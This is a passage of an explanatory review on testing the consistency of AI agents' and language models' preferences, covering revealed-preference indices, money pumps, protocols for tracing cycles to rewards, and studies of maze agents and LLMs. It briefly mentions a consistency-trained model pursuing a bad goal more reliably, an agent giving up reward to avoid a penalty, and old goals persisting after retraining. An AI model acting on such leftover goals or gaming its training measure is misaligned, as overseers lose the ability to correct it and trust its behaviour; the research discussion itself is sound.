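The first condition makes u₂ smaller than u₁ and the second makes u₁ smaller than u₂, so no such numbers exist.

Real choices nearly always contain a few violations, so researchers measure how serious they are. Afriat's critical cost efficiency index measures how far every budget has to shrink before the contradictions disappear. If we count a bundle as within budget only when it needs less than 75% of the charge the robot used, neither day's bundle was within the other day's budget, so the index is 0.75. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) interprets such a score as wasting up to 25% of the budget.

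A high score is weak evidence of consistency if the budgets made contradictions unlikely. For example, if the robot had enough charge on day 1 for every option available on day 2 and more, and it always used its whole charge, no pair of choices could violate GARP. Experimenters therefore check how low a random chooser would score. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) gave four language models 25 budget decisions and simulated 100 random choosers on the same problem. In decisions involving risk, the models' average scores ranged from 0.95 to 1.00, compared with averages of 0.88 to 0.98 in similar experiments on people. The random choosers scored significantly lower than every model, so the test could have detected inconsistent choices.

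### Consistency as a training signal

*Revealed Rationality*, by the MIT economist Isaiah Andrews, proposes using such tests to train AI models as well as to evaluate them. A program would generate budget problems, collect the model's choices and calculate a penalty of 1 minus the index. Nobody would have to label the right answers, since the penalty depends only on whether the choices are consistent with each other. Because Afriat's theorem is an equivalence, a model whose choices satisfy GARP can't fail any other test of utility maximisation on the same choices.

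The index can equal 1 even though GARP fails, if one of the bundles costs exactly as much as the agent spent. Andrews proves that drawing the prices at random from a continuous range avoids this with probability 1. Another option is a money pump index, which measures how much money a trader could extract from the inconsistent choices. At day 1's prices, a trader could buy the robot's day 2 bundle for 9, sell it to the robot for 12 on day 2, and then do the same with the other bundle, for a total profit of 6 on sales of 24. This kind of index is positive exactly when GARP fails, but it can jump when a choice changes slightly, which makes it awkward to train on.

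Andrews also suggests describing each problem in several ways and counting any disagreement between the answers as a violation. The model should keep the same role within each batch, because someone planning a grocery shop has no reason to choose like a fund manager.

The penalty doesn't specify which goals the model should have, and Andrews warns that a perfectly consistent model's beliefs and goals "could be terrible". Training on the penalty alone could make a model with a bad goal pursue it more reliably. Andrews therefore presents the penalty as an addition to other training signals.

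Penalising an agent for measured inconsistency could discourage good behaviour. An agent that takes the nearer prize because each step reduces its reward is maximising its return, but a test that ignores distance would count some of its choices as violations. The agent would then learn to give up some of its original reward to avoid the penalty.

### What a cycle costs

The classic argument against cyclic preferences is that a trader could exploit them with what philosophers call a money pump. Suppose the agent in the table is holding A. For a small fee each time, the trader offers to swap A for C, then C for B, and then B for A. The agent prefers each new prize to the one it gives up, so it accepts every time. It ends up with A again, having paid three fees, and the trader can start over.

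The fees that an agent will pay measure the size of the cycle. Suppose each unit of fee halves the odds that this agent accepts a swap, and that it is equally likely to accept or refuse when the fee is 1 for C, 2 for B and 3 for A. These fees total 6 per lap, which is the loop sum from the Hodge decomposition. If the agent's choices came from scores, the total would be zero, and the trader would have to subsidise at least one swap to keep the agent trading.

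But an agent that plans ahead can avoid paying the trader. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, works through a version in which only the last swap carries a fee and the agent knows all the offers in advance. At the last offer, the agent would pay to swap B for A. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave it with A minus the fee. It prefers to keep C, so it refuses. At the first offer, it swaps A for C, which it prefers, then keeps C and never pays to get A back.

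Whether a money pump works on a trained agent can depend on how the agent was trained, because its value function accounts for later rewards. An agent that has learned the three swaps as separate tasks may keep paying, while one that has learned the whole sequence may stop after the first swap. A failed money pump is therefore weak evidence that the agent's preferences are consistent.

Gustafsson's answer is to change the order of the offers. The agent starts with A and gets up to three offers, and accepting any of them ends the game:

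1. Pay a fee and keep A.
2. Swap A for B.
3. Swap A for C.

The agent can keep A for free by refusing all three offers, but at the third offer it would take C. At the second, it is therefore choosing between B and C, and would take B. At the first, it is choosing between B and A minus the fee. Because it plans ahead and prefers A to B, it pays the fee as long as the fee is small enough.

In an earlier answer by the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, the trader repeats any offer that the agent refuses. Critics objected that the agent had to trust itself to choose rationally even after it had made an irrational choice. Gustafsson's version avoids this objection because every choice that is rational according to the reasoning ends the game.

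*A Deluxe Money Pump* (Dougherty, 2014) describes a money pump that doesn't depend on reasoning backwards. The agent starts with one of each prize, and the trader offers to swap one B and a fee for an A, one C for a B, and one A for a C. The agent prefers to accept each offer, whatever it does about the other two. It therefore accepts all three and ends up with one of each prize again, but less money. Foreseeing this doesn't help the agent, because refusing any single offer would leave it with a combination it likes less.

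Dougherty acknowledges that the measurement works only if the agent's preferences between prizes don't depend on how many it already has, and its decision about one offer doesn't influence its decisions about the others. An experimenter can check the first condition by varying what the agent holds at the start. The second is harder to guarantee in an agent with a memory.

An agent could also escape by treating "A, when I could have had it for free" as a different outcome from "A". This raises the earlier question of what counts as the same outcome. Under Gustafsson's rule, two outcomes are the same if rationality requires indifference between them. For a trained agent, the reward function can determine which outcomes count as the same.

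A money pump measures how much the agent could lose, and the actual loss depends on whether anyone makes the offers. It is also a practical test because all the prizes are the same distance away at a trader's counter, so a cycle caused by a shortcut to one of them should disappear there.

### Tracing a cycle to the reward

A cycle in the table could come from the reward function, but it could also come from the layout, the menu, the timing or the agent's memory. The following protocol rules those out as far as possible:

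1. **Fix the outcome description before testing.** If only the final prize affected the reward, record only the final prize. Test every pair, so that the comparisons form loops.
2. **Equalise the routes.** Put every prize the same number of steps from the start, with the same rewards along the way, and swap their positions between runs. Offer each prize alone first to check that the agent can find it. If the distances can't be equal, vary them and estimate how many extra steps the agent will walk for each prize.
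3. **Keep the menu and the future the same.** Offer exactly two prizes in each run, and end the run at a fixed time whichever one the agent takes, so that its choice can't affect what it can do next. Test larger menus separately.
4. **Reset the agent.** Stop any further learning, and start every run with the same memory, battery level and time remaining.
5. **Do enough runs.** If the agent's true preference is 60% on each link of a cycle, it takes about 240 runs per pair to have an 80% chance of confirming all three links at the 5% level.
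6. **Test several agents.** Train them with the same reward from different random starting points. A cycle that appears in only one of ten is probably an accident of training.

In tests of language models, the prompt's wording can affect choices, much as the layout can in other tests. Chawla and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and with four different prompts, gave the options random labels, and repeated their analysis separately for each combination of prompt and order. A cycle that appears only when results from different prompts are pooled may be due to the wording.

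The experimenter still needs a comparison group because the learning algorithm or the network could have caused the cycle. Suppose there are three investments, adapted from an example by Butler and Blavatskyy (2018) that Butler and Pogrebna describe. A pays 4.1 two thirds of the time and 1 otherwise. B always pays 3.2. C pays 5 one third of the time and 2 otherwise. One group of agents receives the payout as its reward. The other group receives a reward of 1 if the investment it picks pays more than the one it rejects, and 0 otherwise.

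The average payouts are 3.07 for A, 3.2 for B and 3 for C, so the first group should learn the ranking B, A, C. But A pays more than B two thirds of the time, B pays more than C two thirds of the time, and C pays more than A five ninths of the time. The second group should therefore choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Both groups have the same investments, menus and training, so if only the second group chooses in a cycle, the difference in reward is the cause.

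If the cycle disappears under the protocol, the experimenter can bring back one factor at a time. With the earlier prizes worth 10, 9 and 8, moving C three steps closer should restore the cycle in agents trained with a penalty of 1 per step, but should make no difference in agents trained with no step penalty and no discounting.

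## What has been found in trained agents?

No published experiment appears to have changed the form of an agent's reward, or opened a shortcut, and then counted the cycles in its choices. Researchers have instead measured how consistent agents are under one kind of reward, or tested language models that have been through many kinds of training. The closest thing to a controlled experiment is the maze study by Brown and Young.

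### Agents that look for objects in a maze

The goals in the maze study were crosses, diamonds, pluses and rings, each in black, red or blue. Brown and Young trained 12 agents, each to find a different one of these objects. They then made eight copies of each agent and, in a second stage, trained each copy to find a different one of the eight red or black objects. This produced 12 agents trained on one goal and 96 trained on two goals in sequence, or 108 in total. Each stage lasted 3 million steps, and every training episode took place in a new maze.

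The tests used 24 objects, including green ones and two shapes that no agent had seen in training. None of the 108 agents had faced a choice between two objects before. Even so, their choices came close to fitting a ranking, and fitted scores correctly predicted the chosen object in 89.73% of held-out pairs.

A likely reason is that the agents learned to value features. If an object's value is the value of its shape plus the value of its colour, every object has a single value, and choices based on these values fit a ranking. Brown and Young's model of the agents, built on this assumption, predicted the agents' choices better than several alternatives did. Shape mattered more than colour. Agents trained to find a cross were especially likely to pursue other crosses, and black had the least influence.

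The study varied which object earned the reward but not the form of the reward, and every agent had the same step penalty. The test mazes also varied, so neither object in a pair was consistently nearer. Under those conditions, the step penalty could make choices noisier without favouring one object. A shortcut that always led to the same object could have produced a cycle, so the high accuracy doesn't show that step penalties are harmless. Brown and Young also used only one learning algorithm and one type of network, and trained each agent from a single random starting point. Their code is public, so someone could retrain the agents without the step penalty and place the objects at chosen distances.

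### Old goals that survive new training

An agent can have a consistent ranking that doesn't match its latest reward. In the mazes, the features of the first goal kept some of their value after the second stage of training. If the two goals shared a feature, that feature gained value, and the new feature gained less than it otherwise would have.

Brown and Young explain this with a simple rule. Training raises the value of the goal until it reaches a target, and divides the increase among the goal's features. Suppose that every feature starts at 0, the target is 10, and both features get an equal share of the increase:

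| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Red diamond only | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 7.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 7.5 | 2.5 | 5 |

After training on the red cross, the agent already values a red diamond at 5, because it is red. The second stage only has to add another 5. The agent ends up valuing the red diamond at 10 and the red cross at 12.5, so it will usually choose the red cross, which no longer earns a reward. A test of consistency would not reveal this, because the agent's choices fit a ranking.

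The real agents learned some features faster than others, so the effect of training order varied. The effect was also fairly small overall, and a version of the model that ignored training order predicted the agents' choices almost as well as one that included it.

### Comparing a policy with random ones

In 2024, a group on the Astra Fellowship, an AI safety research programme, tried to measure the consistency of a whole policy at once. Richard Ngo was their mentor. They defined the coherence of a policy π as

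coherence(π) = P(π | random reward) / P(π | random policy)

The numerator is the chance of getting π by drawing a reward function at random and then picking an optimal policy for it. The denominator is the chance of getting π by picking an action at random in every state. A policy scores above 1 if it is more likely to come from maximising some reward than from acting at random.

Both probabilities are usually tiny and hard to estimate, so the group trained a classifier instead. Suppose a fair coin decides which of the two methods generates a policy, and the classifier estimates the probability q that it was the random reward. By Bayes' theorem,

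q = P(π | random reward) / [P(π | random reward) + P(π | random policy)]

The coin's probabilities of one half cancel. Dividing q by 1 − q then gives

coherence(π) = q / (1 − q)

So if the classifier is 90% sure that a policy came from a random reward, the policy's coherence is 9.

We can work out the exact scores for a very small case, in which an agent can stay in state A or B or move between them, and each of the four possible transitions gets a random reward between −1 and 1. If the agent hardly discounts the future, the best policy is to settle in A for 35% of these random reward functions, to settle in B for 35%, and to keep moving back and forth for 29%. Staying put in both states is almost never best, because one of them is usually worth leaving for the other. Dividing each percentage by the 25% chance of picking that policy at random gives a coherence of about 1.4 for settling in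 either state, 1.2 for moving back and forth, and 0 for always staying put.

Under the toy coherence theorem, moving back and forth and always staying put are both inconsistent. Moving back and forth scores well here because the moves can earn reward. One commenter similarly argued that rewards at every step reflect immediate payoffs, not long-term goals. The group also tried rewarding only a few transitions, and in later work only terminal states, which is closer to the theorem.

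In MDPs with ten states and four actions, the number of states in which a policy stayed put was the best clue to whether it came from a random reward. The number of options it passed and the number of steps before it started repeating itself also helped, but combining the clues added little. A commenter warned that the number of steps before repetition can mislead. For example, an agent whose default action is to do nothing enters a loop immediately.

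The group then used Taxi, a simple simulation in which an agent drives a passenger to a destination. They trained 50 policies with random rewards on every transition and 50 with random rewards only for terminal states, and their classifiers learned to tell the two kinds apart. As the group expected, the classifiers rated policies trained on the normal taxi task as more coherent than copies with 70 to 80 actions scrambled. But the ratings began to fall once the taxi agents had trained for more than about 10,000 episodes. The classifiers had learned from policies trained for only 1,000 episodes, so they may be unreliable for agents with much more training. The method also doesn't identify which of an agent's choices conflict.

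### Agents that don't anticipate their own choices

A training method can make an agent inconsistent even if its reward depends only on the final state. Karwowski and Douglas (2026), in *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models*, study agents that start as models trained to predict the actions in a set of runs. The agent then chooses each action according to how often it occurs in runs that end in success.

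The example is a mountain race. The runner first chooses between a ridge and a forest, and both paths later fork. On the ridge, one branch leads quickly to the finish, where success is certain, and the other ends in a chasm. In the forest, both branches lead to a slower finish that counts as a success three quarters of the time.

Suppose the original runs choose every branch at random. Half of those that take the ridge succeed, compared with three quarters of those that take the forest. The agent therefore takes the ridge only 40% of the time. But when it does take the ridge, it always avoids the chasm, because no successful run ended there. The ridge is the better choice for this agent, but the agent makes its first choice as if it would choose at random later.

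The runner underestimates how well it will choose, whereas a naive time-inconsistent agent overestimates how well it will keep to its plan. An observer who recorded only which finish the runner reached would wrongly infer that it prefers the slower one.

Karwowski and Douglas define incoherence as the gap between the agent's action probabilities and the probabilities it would use if it took its own later choices into account. In the simplest version, a coherent agent chooses each path in proportion to its own chance of success there. The runner's chance is 1 on the ridge and 0.75 on the other path, so it should take the ridge 57% of the time instead of 40%.

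One remedy is to retrain the agent on its own behaviour. The agent runs the race many times, a new model learns from all those runs, and the new agent again favours actions that lead to success. In this example, each round multiplies the odds of taking the ridge by 4/3:

| Rounds of retraining | Chance of taking the ridge | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 85% |
| 1 | 47% | 87% |
| 2 | 54% | 89% |
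| 10 | 92% | 98% |

Karwowski and Douglas prove that retraining never lowers the average return, and that the policy approaches an optimal one if the original model gives every action a nonzero probability. The agent eventually takes the ridge far more than 57% of the time, so when they prove that incoherence disappears, they are comparing the agent with a rule that becomes more decisive as retraining continues.

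Karwowski and Douglas also tested 140 small random MDPs with up to 122 states. Over four rounds of retraining, incoherence fell as return rose, with an average correlation of −0.978 between the two. These tests used exact calculations, not neural networks. They suggest next testing Decision Transformers, which are neural networks that learn from recorded runs to predict the next action, given a desired return. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes a related problem: if outcomes depend on luck, asking such agents for a high return can make them choose actions that occasionally produce a very high return over actions with a better average return.

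### Language models choosing gambles and investments

Most tests of language models ask them to choose between descriptions, so these tests measure stated preferences. In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) collected 60,000 choices from ten Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. The models chose between pairs of gambles, such as a 7/24 chance of $5.00 or an 8/24 chance of $4.75. The gambles came in five sets of five, and each question appeared in six formats.

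For each model, set and format, Song and colleagues tested whether the majority choices fitted a single ranking and whether some mixture of rankings could explain the choice rates. Only 11 of the 600 tests gave substantial evidence of inconsistency. Ten of these were failures of the mixture test, and one was a failure to fit a single ranking. Six of the 11 occurred when the question gave chances as percentages and put a dollar sign before the prize, which suggests that wording contributed.

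In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) gave twelve models investments described by their expected return and risk. The models' rankings were transitive or very nearly so, but moving an investment to a different position in the list could change how much a model favoured it. Adding a third investment that was clearly worse than one of the original two could also change how strongly a model preferred one of those two to the other. This menu dependence rarely changed the order of the options and mattered mainly when a model was close to indifferent.

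Other results vary with the task and the prompt. *Revealed Rationality* cites a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 made budget decisions with an average efficiency index above 0.997, but each decision involved only two goods. It also cites Wen's 2025 finding that giving a model a role, such as economist or biotechnology expert, made its budget decisions much less consistent.

### Moral choices and misleading averages

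Language models are less consistent when they weigh moral principles against each other. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two moral violations was worse. The violations involved seven principles, including fairness, loyalty and avoiding physical harm. Each model faced six sets of violations, from more to less severe, with the options in both orders, making 60 sets of choices in total.

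The majority choices fitted a single ranking in 36 of the 60 sets (60%). Seven principles form 21 pairs, and if a coin flip decided each pair, the choices would fit a ranking only about 0.24% of the time. But the rankings were often weak. Only eight sets, six of them from GPT-5.2, showed the model favouring the higher-ranked option at least 90% of the time in every pair.

The order of the options had a large effect. Wasson and colleagues compared 30 pairs of sets that differed only in which option came first. In 26 pairs, reversing the order changed the ranking or the pattern of violations. In one case, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation with one order and as the second least serious with the other.

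Averaging hid these problems. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all 12 sets, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, and those four rankings were very similar. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking didn't match the ranking from any single set. Averaging can remove cycles because a cycle in one set and the opposite cycle in another cancel out. Pooling answers can also create a cycle, even when the answers come from three consistent raters.

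The models in this study had to answer without reasoning first. That could matter, because *Revealed Rationality* cites work by Tak and colleagues (2026) in which models that used extra reasoning violated the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms much less.

### Can a language model have several rankings?

Chawla and colleagues asked seven open-weight models to compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes, with 50 items in each task. They found more inconsistency than random noise around a single ranking could explain, even when they analysed each prompt and presentation order separately. For example, in dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

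A model may contain several consistent rankings and use a different one from answer to answer. A mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. The number of rankings needed varied widely. In the moral dilemmas, it was one for Gemma 4 31B and the equivalent of nearly five for DeepSeek-R1 14B.

These rankings don't necessarily represent different values. Qwen 2.5 14B needed the equivalent of 4.5 rankings for half-lives, although the isotopes have only one correct order. Its extra rankings probably reflect patterns of error, and some rankings in the moral task could too.

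Wasson and colleagues found much less support for mixtures, which fitted only 13 of their 60 sets. Chawla and colleagues' result is compatible with this, because they tested whether several rankings predict choices better than one. Wasson and colleagues tested whether any mixture could account for all the choice rates in a set, and a mixture can fail that test even if it predicts choices better than a single ranking.

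### Does preference training make models more consistent?

Developers usually train a language model to predict text and then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Of these studies, only the Llama experiment directly compares models before and after the further training. All 11 failures came from the further-trained versions (chat and instruct), seven of them from Llama 3 8B Instruct.

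This is weak evidence that preference training reduces consistency. The further training had several parts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning from people's preferences. Models without strong preferences can also pass the tests more easily. A model that picked every gamble half the time would pass both tests, because those rates fit a ranking with ties and also an even mixture of opposite rankings. If the base models chose more randomly, that could explain why they passed. Song and colleagues suggest that the further training contributed to the failures, but say they can't determine the cause.

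Training can also give a model a chosen preference. Buchanan and Foster trained an open model to follow a particular utility function for return and risk, and its choices closely matched the intended attitude to risk. Their training signal was based on a single ranking, but comparisons pooled from different people may not reflect one.

Comparisons made by other language models may also lack a consistent ranking. *LFQA-HP-1M*, a 2026 study of long answers to questions, found rates of cycles in models' judgments of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Developers who use such judgments for training could pass these cycles on to the trained agent.

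### Training on preferences that cycle

Some newer training methods, such as Nash learning from human feedback, allow preferences to cycle. In March 2026, Rawat noted that nobody had tested whether language models trained this way satisfy the axioms of revealed preference. Nobody appears to have tested this since.

Researchers have tested whether a preference model can learn a cycle. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) used sets of four responses in which one response beat the other three, and those three formed a cycle. Accuracy rose from 50% to a plateau at 75%, and then to nearly 100% for the better models. A model that had learned which response is best but was still guessing about the rest would score 75%, because it would get three of the six pairs right and, on average, half of the other three. This experiment tested predictions of preferences, not the choices of an agent trained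 on them. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does train a language model, using a preference model that can represent cycles.

*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) reports the closest experiment on agents. It trained policies to choose among three actions using preferences that did not fit a single ranking, and tested whether each method approached the equilibrium mixture of actions. With methods that fitted a reward model, the policy could settle on one arbitrary action if the reward model was updated too rarely, like the language model that always writes A. More frequent updates made learning unstable.

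The experiment recorded how often the policy chose each action, averaged over all of training. It didn't offer the trained policy two actions at a time, which an observer would need to find a cycle. A policy trained only with all three actions available might do anything when one is missing.
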